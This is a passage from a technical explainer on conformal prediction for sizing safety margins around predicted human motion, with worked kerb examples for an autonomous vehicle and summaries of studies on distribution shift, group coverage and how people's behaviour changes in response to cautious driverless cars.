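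Dividing each error by a typical error for that time step fixes this. Suppose the typical error is 0.1 m after half a second and 0.4 m after 2 s. Each encounter's score is its largest ratio of actual to typical error. If the 90th smallest score is 2.5, the margin is 0.25 m after half a second and 1 m after 2 s. The margin at 2 s was 0.8 m when it had to hold only at that moment, so covering the whole path adds 0.2 m there. The typical errors have to come from recordings outside the calibration data, or the proof doesn't apply.

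The same approach works for several people. Lindemann and colleagues scored each scene by the error for its worst-predicted pedestrian, which gives everyone in the scene the same margin. This margin grows with the number of people, because the largest of several errors is usually larger than any given person's. The guarantee for a margin calibrated on scenes with three pedestrians does not extend to a crowd of thirty, and they left varying numbers of people to future work.

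### Predicting a whole body

A robot arm working beside a person must predict where the person's hands, elbows and head will be. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) used camera images to predict the positions of 13 joints at 10 moments over the next 0.4 s. Their model also estimated the uncertainty of each position. They divided each error by this estimate, ranked the results and used them to size a sphere around each predicted position, aiming for a miss rate of 0.01%.

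That makes 130 positions per forecast. Their main method set a separate threshold for each position, without correcting for predicting 130 at once. They compared it with a single threshold based on the largest scaled error in each forecast, which is meant to cover all 130 together. For the same target, dividing the risk among the positions would have needed about 1.3 million calibration cases, while the largest-error method needs 9,999.

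| Method | Median volume | 95th-percentile volume | Joint positions missed | Estimated chance of any miss in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit of 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0.0005% | 0.29% |
| Separate thresholds | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 0.016% | 1.3% |
| Single threshold | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0.0001% | 0.046% |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 0.68% | 18% |

The separate thresholds gave sets with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the physical limit. A single threshold covering the whole body at once required more than four times that volume, though its sets were still usually smaller than the physical ones. But when the model was very uncertain, the single-threshold sets were about twice as large as the physical limit. A designer could keep only the part of each set within the physical limit, provided that people do stay within that limit. Without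 calibration, the model's own uncertainty estimates led to 68 times as many misses as intended (last row).

A missed joint endangers someone only if the robot is close enough to hit it. Thumm and colleagues therefore replayed the failed forecasts at random positions around a simulated robot. With the separate thresholds, four of 265 billion placements led to a contact that the safety check failed to prevent. Assuming that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour, they calculate with 99.999% confidence that there would be at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours. This just meets the limit of one per million hours for the safety level that such robots commonly need, although certification also requires safeguards such as fault-tolerant hardware. The single threshold lowered the bound from 0.95 to about 0.02.

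The calibration data for these results were half of one person's recordings, and the test data came from only one other person. Consecutive forecasts also share 49 of their 50 input poses, so thousands of them may contain only a few distinct movements. Thumm and colleagues reduced the sample size to account for this overlap when they estimated the failure rate, but no such adjustment can show how coverage would vary between workers.

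The meaning of a coverage figure for human motion also depends on whether it applies to a single coordinate, a joint or the whole body. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, calibrated 95% intervals on 512 short stretches of movement and tested them on 1,024 more. Their intervals apply to each coordinate of each joint separately. Even if every interval met its target, a joint could lie outside the box formed by its three intervals up to 15% of the time, and some part of the body could be outside far more often. Hossain and colleagues describe scores based on the largest error as stricter and more conservative.

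### What an average can hide

Coverage of 90% is an average over everyone the vehicle meets. If one person in ten at the kerb is a child, a margin that contains every adult and no children has 90% coverage. If one in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a margin with 99% coverage could exclude every wheelchair user. These proportions are invented, but the proof does not rule them out. The margin is most likely to leave out the people the model predicts worst, and a model tends to predict people worse if they are rare in its training data. Collecting more encounters with the same mix of people does not help, because average coverage can stay at 90% while the children remain outside the margin.

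The same can happen with outcomes. If fewer than one person in ten steps off the kerb, a 90% prediction set can miss every one of them and still meet its coverage target.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every description of a person, down to their exact height, speed and direction of gaze. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the descriptions vary continuously, no method can guarantee this for every population and still produce useful sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the result to earlier work by Vovk, Lei and Wasserman.

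The proof takes any description and any position, such as the middle of the road. It supposes that a tiny fraction ε of the population fits that description exactly, and that all of these people end up in the middle of the road. For the guarantee to hold, the prediction set for someone who fits the description must include the middle of the road at least 90% of the time. But the chance that any of these people appear among $n$ recordings is at most $n\varepsilon$. When ε is small enough, the recordings look just like those from the ordinary population, so the set must include the middle of the road for the ordinary population too. The same argument applies to every other position, so at the kerb the prediction set would have to fill at least 90% of the 4 m disc on average.

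A weaker guarantee is possible, but it still requires a large margin. Suppose the designer wants 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 5% of encounters, without specifying the groups. An overall risk level of 0.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell on one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. With 99 encounters, this again requires the 4 m margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of prediction sets with this guarantee, which leaves little room for a method that produces smaller ones.

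### Separate groups and scaled margins

If the designer can name the groups in advance, each can have its own margin, set from that group's ranked calibration errors. The general form of this method, *Mondrian conformal prediction*, guarantees the chosen coverage within each group. It needs more data, because the 1/(n + 1) limit applies to each group separately. If 9 of the 99 encounters involve children, the children's margin at a 10% risk level is the largest of the nine errors. At 5%, nine errors are too few to give a finite margin, so the vehicle must allow for everything a child could physically do.

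The vehicle also has to recognise which group a person belongs to. If it misclassifies some children as adults, the guarantee for children covers only the people it classifies as children, rather than all children. Coverage is also an average within each group, so it can hide poor coverage of, say, children on scooters. Splitting the group again would leave even fewer recordings for setting each margin.

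To calibrate by outcome, the designer takes the calibration encounters in which someone stepped into the road and looks up the probability the model had given to that step. With 19 such encounters and a 10% risk level, the vehicle must plan for a step whenever the model's probability is at least the second lowest of those 19. It will then plan for at least 90% of steps into the road. If the model often gives similar probabilities of stepping out to people who stay put, the vehicle will brake for many of them too. With fewer than nine calibration encounters in which someone stepped out, it must plan for a step every time.

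Scaled scores replace fixed groups with a margin that depends on the model's uncertainty about each person, as in the work on body joints. The designer divides each calibration error by the error the model predicted, ranks the resulting scores, and chooses one to multiply by the predicted error for each new person. If the chosen score is 2, a person with a predicted error of 0.3 m gets a margin of 0.6 m, and the vehicle passes them. A person with a predicted error of 0.9 m gets a margin of 1.8 m, and the vehicle brakes.

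This helps only to the extent that the model's estimated uncertainty is higher for the people it predicts badly. On one standard set of motion recordings, Hossain and colleagues found that the tenth of cases with the highest estimated uncertainty had errors 1.79 times the average, so their estimate did identify harder cases. But scaling still guarantees coverage only on average. If the model predicts with low estimated uncertainty that a child will stay on the pavement, the child gets a small margin, however often the model has been wrong about children. Ranking the scaled scores separately for children would correct this, if there are enough recordings of them.

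## Allowing for people who differ from the calibration data

A margin set by ranking past errors can lose its coverage under distribution shift. The shift may come from outside the vehicle, as when a margin set on one city's summer recordings is used in another city, in winter, in denser crowds or near a new school. (Shift caused by the vehicle's own driving needs different methods.) The designer's options for handling an outside shift depend on how much they know about it.

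### How forecasts fare in dangerous scenes

Most recorded traffic is uneventful, so a model can do well overall and still forecast badly in the few scenes where someone could get hurt. In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) measured this on about 170,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. They gave each scene a danger score, based on measures such as the time left before two road users would collide. Some scenes look safe only because somebody braked early, so they also calculated what would have happened if a road user had carried on at the same speed, as a distracted driver might. They then trained forecasting models on the lower-scoring scenes and tested them on the top 20%.

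For comparison, they repeated the exercise with scenes held out at random and with scenes that had unfamiliar road layouts and movements. The table shows the results for MTR, then the best model on Waymo's leaderboard. Each cell gives the figure for familiar scenes, then for held-out ones. A path counts as a collision if it runs into another road user's recorded path.

| Held-out scenes | Average position error | Collisions per forecast | Collisions per recorded path |
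|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 → 0.73 m | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Unfamiliar layouts | 0.69 → 0.71 m | 0.060 → 0.051 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| Most dangerous | 0.72 → 0.74 m | 0.044 → 0.100 | 0.005 → 0.017 |

In the dangerous scenes, MTR's forecast paths collided with other road users more than twice as often, although its average position error rose by only 2 cm. A second model showed the same pattern. Part of the increase comes from the scenes themselves, since the recorded paths also collided more often by this measure. After subtracting the recorded paths' rate, the collision rate still rose from 0.039 to 0.083. Unfamiliar layouts lowered the collision rate, so a change of surroundings does not always make forecasts more dangerous.

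A designer who checked only the average position error would conclude that almost nothing had changed, because that average hides the largest errors and ignores their direction. Stoler and colleagues partly closed the gap by giving dangerous scenes more weight in training and penalising forecast collisions. MTR's collision rate in those scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its position error rose from 0.74 m to 0.89 m.

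### When the designer knows the new mix of people

Suppose that one person in eleven at the original kerb is a child, so that 9 of the 99 calibration encounters involve children. The vehicle then moves to a school, where half the people are children. *Weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for this by counting some recordings more than others. The weight of a recording is

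$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $x$ is what the vehicle can observe about the person, and the two probabilities are how common such people are in the new place and the old one. A child's recording gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ (1/11) = 5.5, and an adult's gets 0.5 ÷ (10/11) = 0.55.

The designer sorts the errors as before but adds up their weights instead of counting ranks. The margin is the error at which the running sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new person, whose error is still unknown. If that person is a child, the total is 99 + 5.5 = 104.5, and the running sum must reach 94.05. Leaving out one child's recording would lower the sum to 93.5, so the margin has to cover all nine recorded children. If the largest error, 2.6 m, came from a child, the margin rises from 0.8 m to 2.6 m and the vehicle brakes.

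Weighting works only if people of a given description behave as they did before. Children running to meet friends at a school gate may behave differently from children walking to the shops with a parent, and weights based on age cannot correct for that. The weights are easy to calculate for two groups, but harder when $x$ includes speed, gaze and weather. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, note that accurate ratios can be hard to estimate. If a kind of person never appears in the old population, no ratio exists and there is no recording to weight.

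### When the designer knows only the size of the change

*Robust conformal prediction* enlarges the margin until coverage holds for every population within a stated distance of the calibration population. The designer needs to know only a limit on how much people have changed, not how they have changed. The meaning of that limit depends on how the designer measures distance.

*Total variation*, written ρ here, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same event. If ρ is 0.05, no event has become more than five percentage points more or less common. Staying inside the margin is one such event, which gives the coverage-loss theorem:

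$$\text{coverage in use} \ \ge\ \text{coverage in the calibration population} - \rho$$

To keep coverage at 1 − α, the designer therefore calibrates at 1 − α + ρ, and the rank from the basic method becomes

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil$$

With 99 encounters and a 10% risk level, the vehicle at the kerb gets these margins:

| Allowed shift ρ | Calibrate at | Rank | Margin | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
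| 0 | 90% | 90 | 0.8 m | passes |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95 | 1.1 m | passes |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 | 2.6 m | brakes |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100 | 4 m (physical limit) | brakes |

A simplified formula in Aolaritei and colleagues' paper is slightly more cautious and gives the 96th error for a shift of 0.05. Allowing for a shift of ρ has the same effect on the margin as lowering the risk level by ρ. The allowed shift must therefore be smaller than the risk level, so at a risk level of 1%, a shift of one percentage point is too large. Collecting more recordings does not relax this limit, because if a tenth of people might do anything at all, they might all leave any margin the designer could choose.

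Total variation works well for a small new minority whose behaviour nobody has recorded, such as riders of newly introduced rental scooters who make up at most 5% of the people at the kerb. It works poorly for a large change in the mix of familiar people. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, prove that if behaviour within each group stays the same, the total variation is at most half the sum of the changes in the groups' shares. At the school, the children's share rises by 41 points and the adults' share falls by 41, so the limit is 0.41. No finite margin can allow for a total variation of 0.41 at a 10% risk level. Weighting handled the same change with 99 recordings because it uses information that total variation does not use, namely which people have become more common.

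An *f-divergence* measures how many times more or less common each behaviour has become. It averages a function $f$ of that ratio over the calibration population, and the choice of $f$ determines how heavily large ratios count. Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed robust conformal prediction for this family of measures. With the chi-squared divergence, for which $f(x) = (x-1)^2$, a margin with coverage $b$ in the calibration population keeps at least

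$$b - \sqrt{r\,b\,(1-b)}$$

in any population within divergence $r$. The designer raises $b$ until this equals 1 − α and uses the error at rank $\lceil (n+1)b \rceil$. For $r$ = 0.05, $b$ is about 95%, which again gives a margin of 1.1 m.

The two measures differ more for large shifts. The change in the mix at the school has a chi-squared divergence of at most 2.025, so $b$ has to be about 99.55%. The 99 encounters are too few for this, but 221 would be enough, and the margin would be the largest error among them. A finite margin is possible because a limit on the chi-squared divergence allows rare behaviour to become several times more common but rules out behaviour that never occurs in the calibration population. That is reasonable when the same kinds of people turn up in different proportions, but unsafe when a new kind of road user appears, such as the first scooters.

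Neither measure accounts for how far people move. If ice put everyone 10 cm further from their forecast positions, the total variation could easily exceed 0.10 and rule out a finite margin, even though 10 cm of extra margin would be enough. The *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*, which Aolaritei and colleagues use, avoids this by describing a shift with two numbers, ε and ρ. Everyone's error may change by up to ε, and a share ρ of people may do anything. The margin is then the error at the rank given above for ρ, plus ε.

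With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 m, the margin is 1.3 m and the vehicle passes. If ε rises to 0.5 m, the margin is 1.6 m and the vehicle brakes. Setting ε to zero leaves only the total-variation correction, while setting ρ to zero limits the shift by its *∞-Wasserstein distance*, the furthest that any error has to move to turn one population's errors into the other's. Using both numbers suits a change such as the arrival of winter, when everybody walks a little differently and a few people behave in ways that the summer recordings do not contain.

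Like the basic method, all these corrections guarantee coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine the allowance for shift with one for an unlucky calibration set. Both allowances use up part of the same 10% risk level. If a designer with 99 encounters wants to be 95% sure of 90% coverage, allowing for a total-variation shift of 0.05 raises the margin from the 95th smallest error to the 98th. Long and colleagues' simplest formula is more cautious. It adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/(2n)}$ to the calibration level for this degree of confidence, and with the same allowed shift it gives no finite margin until the designer has about 640 encounters.

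### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

Sometimes the vehicle can observe the cause of a shift, such as traffic density or poor visibility. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use such observations to produce calibration data to order. Their main version works as follows:

1. Record encounters under a range of conditions. Use them to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, to generate the forecast errors typical of each condition.
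2. In operation, measure the current condition.
3. Generate several hundred forecast errors for that condition and rank them to set the margin.
4. Enlarge the margin to allow for the difference between generated errors and real ones.
5. Plan a path that avoids the resulting prediction sets, and repeat the planning at the next time step.

The allowed shift in step 4 only has to cover the diffusion model's inaccuracy, not the whole difference between a quiet street and a crowded one. If the model is accurate, the margin can be much smaller than a robust margin based on old recordings.

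Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor, where a robot car had to get past two moving agents controlled by a standard collision-avoidance program. Across ten environments, the agents' destinations shifted step by step to the side. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five environments and held out the other five as new conditions. The car identified the current condition from the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage over the whole run.

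When the car had to follow a plan made at the start, margins from fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations. Margins from generated data without the correction in step 4 also led to some violations. With the correction, the car was almost perfectly safe and coverage met the target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions in the uncorrected versions, even where coverage was poor. A low collision rate is weak evidence that a margin is right, because a car that keeps replanning can recover from forecast errors larger than its margins.

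Planning alone took about 42 ms per step. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, the total stayed below 0.5 s, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But their simulation advanced in steps of 0.125 s, so a planner that needed the full 0.5 s would fall behind, and the vehicle approaching the kerb would travel 2.5 m in those 0.5 s. They describe the margins as not overly conservative, but the only drawback they quantify is computing time. Longer journeys or unnecessary detours would be a better measure of conservatism.

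The test conditions were also favourable. The agents followed fixed rules, and the sideways speed that the car measured was closely tied to the main thing the researchers had varied. Traffic density is a much weaker guide to whether a particular pedestrian will step off a kerb. The new environments also lay mostly between ones already represented in the diffusion model's data. For a condition with no data of its own, the method estimates the model's inaccuracy from the most similar conditions on record, which is of little use for a city's first snowfall.

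One version of the correction also has a mathematical gap. It adds a theoretical limit on the diffusion model's root-mean-square error (the 2-Wasserstein distance) to the margin. Adding a fixed distance is valid only for a limit on the *largest* error, because the average error can be small even when a few errors are large. If the root-mean-square limit is 0.1 m, up to 4% of people could still be more than 0.5 m further from the forecast than the generated errors suggest. The Lévy–Prokhorov correction with ρ = 0.04 and ε = 0.5 m would give a valid margin. If the generated errors matched the 99 recorded ones, that margin would be at least 1.3 m, whereas adding 0.1 m gives 0.9 m.

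Real recordings are still needed, however many errors the diffusion model generates. A million generated errors would be enough to estimate a margin for a risk level of one in a hundred thousand, but the model learned what rare behaviour looks like from a limited number of real encounters.

### Choosing how much shift to allow

Every robust margin depends on a limit on how much people may differ from the calibration data, and those data cannot confirm that limit. Long and colleagues mention choosing it from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or treating it as an adjustable setting. A designer can adjust the limit to see how quickly the margin grows, but this does not establish that people in the next city will fall within it.

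The designer can at least make the task smaller by limiting only the shift in forecast errors. People in another city may dress differently and walk on wider pavements but still depart from their forecasts as often as people at home. Feldman and colleagues point out that transforming data can never increase the total variation between two populations, so the shift in a single error per encounter is no larger than the shift in the encounters themselves. The size of the shift still depends on which error the designer chooses. In the *SafeShift* scenes, a designer would have found almost no shift in average position error but a large one in the number of forecast collisions.

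To measure the shift, the designer needs recordings from the new place. Suppose the designer records 50 people there and 8 of them leave the 0.8 m margin. This 16% miss rate suggests a shift of at least 0.06, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. A cautious designer would have to allow for a shift of 0.19, which leaves no finite margin. But the designer could instead set the margin from these 50 recordings alone, using their 46th smallest error, which gives 90% coverage in the new place without any assumption about shift. Robust methods are therefore most useful before such recordings exist, when the designer has the least evidence about how large a shift to allow for.

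Earlier moves can give some evidence. If the designer has measured the shift from the home city to ten others, and the next city is as likely as any of them to have the largest shift, its shift has a one in eleven chance of exceeding all ten. But ten cities is a small sample, and the largest of their shifts may already be too big for an allowance that has to fit within a 10% risk level.

A limit based on the shares of different groups assumes that no new group appears. Feldman and colleagues tested a case where one does, using a system that warns when a simulated quadcopter is about to crash. They calibrated it on 25 recorded crashes, with a target miss rate of 5%, and varied the quadcopter's starting position, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. When the recordings included both kinds of crash, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tried.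 When one kind was absent from the recordings, the miss rate rose steeply as that kind became more common. Their system flags any state that resembles a recorded crash, so a few examples of each kind are enough. A few examples may not be enough for a single margin at a kerb, because a handful of recorded children could leave the 90th error unchanged.

Even when the physical change is known, it is also hard to work out how large an allowance to make. Aolaritei and colleagues added a known amount of noise to images and could calculate a provable limit on how much the scores would change, but the limit was so loose that they chose a smaller factor by hand. Coverage still met the target in their tests, though the proof no longer applied.

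If the limit is too low, coverage can fall below the target by as much as the shortfall. For example, a designer might allow for a shift of 0.05 when the true shift is 0.12. The 1.1 m margin has 95% coverage in the calibration population, so it could have as little as 83% in the new one. Coverage may be higher, since the theorem describes the least favourable population at that distance. The vehicle cannot detect the problem until people start leaving the margin more often than they should. Methods that adjust the margin during operation can then respond.

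If the limit is too high, the vehicle again plans for the worst case. Aolaritei and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when a model trained on wildlife-camera photographs from some locations had to identify animals at others. The smallest prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible classes, and raising ρ or ε further only made the sets larger. The researchers found these values of ρ and ε using labelled photographs from the new locations, but a designer preparing for an unfamiliar city has no equivalent data. At the kerb, a small increase in ρ takes the vehicle from too little caution to too much. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.09 makes the vehicle brake for a person standing still, and from 0.10 onwards the calibration data have no influence on the margin.

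## Allowing for the system's own effect on people

A vehicle's own driving can make its margin out of date. The designer uses forecast errors to set the margin, which determines when the vehicle brakes. People then respond to how the vehicle drives, and their response changes the forecast errors. This is *policy-induced shift*, a distribution shift caused by a change in the system's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its actions.

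Suppose the vehicle braked in all 99 encounters that produced the 0.8 m margin at the kerb. With that margin, it will now pass instead of braking, but nobody in the recordings faced a vehicle that kept going. Some people might jump back and others might run across ahead of it. New recordings would give a new margin, which might change the vehicle's driving again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Robust conformal prediction needs a limit, set in advance, on how much people's behaviour will shift, but here that limit depends on the margin the designer is trying to choose.

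### How people respond to cautious vehicles

On real roads, drivers tend to leave less room when they cut in front of a driverless car than a human-driven one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymos and 9.57 m for the human drivers. A difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 m and 9.25 m). However, gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%).

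These figures do not show that drivers were taking advantage of the Waymos. Alhuraish and colleagues could not observe drivers' intentions, and they note that a Waymo keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may make room for cut-ins. The cars cutting in were also faster than the Waymos, by a median of 6.9 km/h, so most of the gaps were opening, which makes a short gap less dangerous than if it were closing. The researchers recommend that driverless cars keep at least 2 m of extra distance, but if longer distances lead to more cut-ins, the extra distance would change the gaps they measured.

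*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test in which a professional drove a Toyota Prius past 18 male drivers in the Netherlands, driving the same way on every run. On some runs the car carried a dummy laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. As it approached at 40 km/h, each participant signalled the last moment he would pull out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car appeared to be driving itself.

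Some participants then read that the self-driving car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. Their average gap fell from 8.8 s to 7.6 s. After overtaking, they moved back in 1.3 s ahead of the car, compared with 1.7 s for participants without this information. They did not follow the car any more closely. Soni and colleagues point out that behaviour changed only in front of the car, where participants could expect it to keep them safe.

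The participants were responding to their beliefs about the car, since its driving did not change. The sample was small, two-thirds of the participants worked in science or engineering, and nobody actually pulled out. People may also respond in opposite directions. In a Chinese field test that Soni and colleagues summarise, drivers who believed in automated vehicles followed them closely, while sceptics kept further back.

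Driving simulators and surveys give further evidence, though participants face no physical risk. In a simulator trial by TRL, a British transport research organisation, participants pulled into smaller gaps at junctions when more of the traffic was automated. The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people hesitated to cross in front of automated vehicles, but tended to accept shorter gaps when an automated vehicle gave way in the near lane and a conventional vehicle was coming in the far lane. Respondents to an Australian survey of 493 people reported a greater intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones.

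Some drivers exploit Waymo's caution. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her*, the woman says she goes first at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. According to WSJ, Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, but Waymo has since made them more assertive. Recordings of how people treated the cars before this change may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat them now.

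Game-theoretic models predict stronger effects, because they assume that people pursue their own advantage. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball compares crossing the street to the game of chicken, in which the player who refuses to swerve wins. Pedestrians who know that a car will always stop can cross whenever it has room to brake, so he predicts that driverless cars will be slow in dense city centres.

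*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) models people who can either push ahead or hold back, and who gradually shift towards whichever has served them better. If machines always yield, pushing ahead works better, and eventually everyone does it. At the model's stop-sign junction, the risk per encounter is 0.078% when both sides hold back and 0.109% when the person pushes ahead and the machine yields. But in a high-speed lane change, where it can be dangerous for both to slow down, the same change lowers the risk from 0.057% to 0.044%. So even in a model that assumes people will exploit the machine, exploitation can make encounters safer or more dangerous.

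### Lowering the margin in steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do not try to predict how people will respond to a new policy. They limit how far people's paths could move and change the policy in steps:

1. Start with a margin that is known to be safe, however large. At the kerb, this is the physical limit of 4 m.
2. Drive with that margin for an *episode*, a period in which the policy stays the same, and record people's paths.
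3. Score each path by its largest forecast error and rank the scores to find $q$, the margin that would have been enough under this policy.
4. Add an allowance for how far people's paths could move when the policy changes. The total is the new margin.
5. Plan with the new margin and return to step 2.

Step 4 is circular because the allowance depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin. The researchers' simpler solution uses a single number, κ, which combines how much the vehicle's plan changes per metre of margin with how far a person's path can move in response to that change. If κ is 0.25, changing the margin by 1 m can move a person's path by at most 0.25 m.

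Let $r$ be the present margin and $r'$ the new one. If the margin is shrinking, the policy change can move people by at most $\kappa(r - r')$, so the smallest safe choice satisfies

$$r' = q + \kappa(r - r'), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r' = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa}$$

With κ = 0.25 and $q$ staying at 0.8 m, the margin at the kerb shrinks as follows:

| Episode | Present margin $r$ | Measured $q$ | Allowance | New margin $r'$ |
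|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 0.8 m | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
| 2 | 1.44 m | 0.8 m | 0.13 m | 0.93 m |
| 3 | 0.93 m | 0.8 m | 0.03 m | 0.83 m |

Without the allowance, the margin would drop straight from 4 m to 0.8 m. That 3.2 m change could move people's paths by up to 0.8 m, so the vehicle might need a margin of 1.6 m while using only 0.8 m. If people respond more strongly, the margin has to shrink more slowly, so with κ = 0.75 the first update would give 2.17 m.

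When $q$ is larger than the present margin, the new margin is $(q - \kappa r)/(1 - \kappa)$. This is larger than $q$ because widening the margin also changes the policy. For example, if $q$ rose to 1.1 m while the vehicle was using a margin of 0.93 m, the new margin would be 1.16 m. Both formulas require $\kappa$ to be less than 1.

The method guarantees that under each new policy at least 90% of people stay within the margin, unless the latest recordings were unlucky. To keep the chance of unlucky recordings to 5%, the researchers use a higher rank when they calculate $q$. This takes at least 150 encounters per episode, so the 99 at the kerb would not be enough. The 5% applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates the chance of at least one unlucky set of recordings could be as high as 64%. With 1,000 encounters per episode, a designer could keep the chance across all 20 updates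 below 5% by using the 955th smallest error instead of the 939th.

A separate proof shows that the margin settles at a final value if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from that value by at most 2κ/(1 + κ) when the margin shrinks and 2κ/(1 − κ) when it grows. Updates that shrink the margin therefore bring it closer to its final value for any κ below 1, but updates that grow it are certain to do so only when κ is below 1/3. The coverage guarantee for each episode does not depend on this limit.

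### Two simulated tests

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car passing a pedestrian over 5 s, with 1,000 runs per episode. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s, plus up to 1 m/s away from the car when it came close. They deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. The car had to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, so it planned to stay at least 0.8 m plus the margin from the pedestrian's forecast position.

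The margin settled at about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the researchers left out the allowance in step 4, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin stabilised. Coverage also collapsed with two fixed margins of about 0.54 m, one measured in the first episode and the other with pedestrians who did not react to the car.

A pedestrian can leave the *tube*, the prediction set for the whole path, without being hit, for example by leaving on the side away from the car. The simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car, so many departures were probably harmless. The test also left out the behaviour that Millard-Ball and Zhang and colleagues worry about, because this pedestrian could not learn that the car was cautious and step in front of it.

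The second simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others, with κ set to 0.6. Its margin shrank from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and about 1.02 m after five. Its score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%. If $q$ had stayed at its first measured value of about 1.31 m, the margin would still have been 1.36 m after five updates, so the other quadcopters must have become easier to predict as the policy changed.

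No collisions occurred with any method, including a fixed margin of 1.31 m and an updated margin with no allowance. The experiment shows that the method can reduce excess caution, but not that the allowance prevents collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little. The margins were also generous, since quadcopters counted as colliding only within 11.5 cm of each other.

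The convergence proof does not cover this test, because 0.6 is above 1/3. The margin settled anyway, as expected, since it was mostly shrinking, but the proof would not rule out growing swings if the margin had to expand. The researchers also calculated $q$ separately for each neighbour and used the largest value. That guarantees 90% coverage for each of the five neighbours, but only 50% for all five at once. Scoring each run by its worst-predicted neighbour would have guaranteed 90% for all five at once.

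### When the policy jumps

The formula with κ assumes that the plan changes smoothly with the margin. At the kerb, the plan jumps at a margin of 1.5 m, where the vehicle switches from braking to passing. Going from 1.51 m to 1.49 m changes the plan as much as going from 4 m to 0.8 m, so no finite κ can describe the change. The first update in the example crosses this threshold, from 4 m to 1.44 m, so its 0.64 m allowance is unjustified.

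Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove smoothness for planning problems that are convex and have a single best plan. In a convex problem, roughly, any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Driving near a pedestrian can break this condition, because a plan halfway between stopping before the pedestrian and passing in front might hit them. The proof doesn't cover even the simulated car, because it could pass the pedestrian on either side.

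The researchers' other solution avoids the smoothness assumption but needs more computing. It computes the actual plan for each candidate margin and accepts the smallest margin that covers $q$ plus the distance people might move in response to that plan. Suppose switching from braking to passing could cause people at the kerb to move by up to 0.5 m. Passing then requires a margin of 1.3 m, which is below the 1.5 m threshold, so the vehicle can pass. If the switch could cause them to move by up to 0.9 m, passing would require 1.7 m, and the vehicle must keep braking.

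A jump can also prevent the margin from settling on one value. Suppose people need a margin of 0.8 m when the vehicle brakes and 1.7 m when it passes, perhaps because a passing vehicle makes some of them run. If the designer simply recalibrated the margin after each episode, the vehicle would alternate between braking and passing forever.

If people exploit caution, the large initial margin that makes the method safe can keep the vehicle needlessly cautious. Suppose people need a margin of 1.7 m when the vehicle brakes, because they step out in front of it, but only 0.8 m when it passes. Whether the vehicle brakes or passes, its recordings then support continuing to do so. Starting from 4 m, the κ formula brings the margin down towards 1.7 m, and the vehicle keeps braking, so it never records people standing back as it passes.

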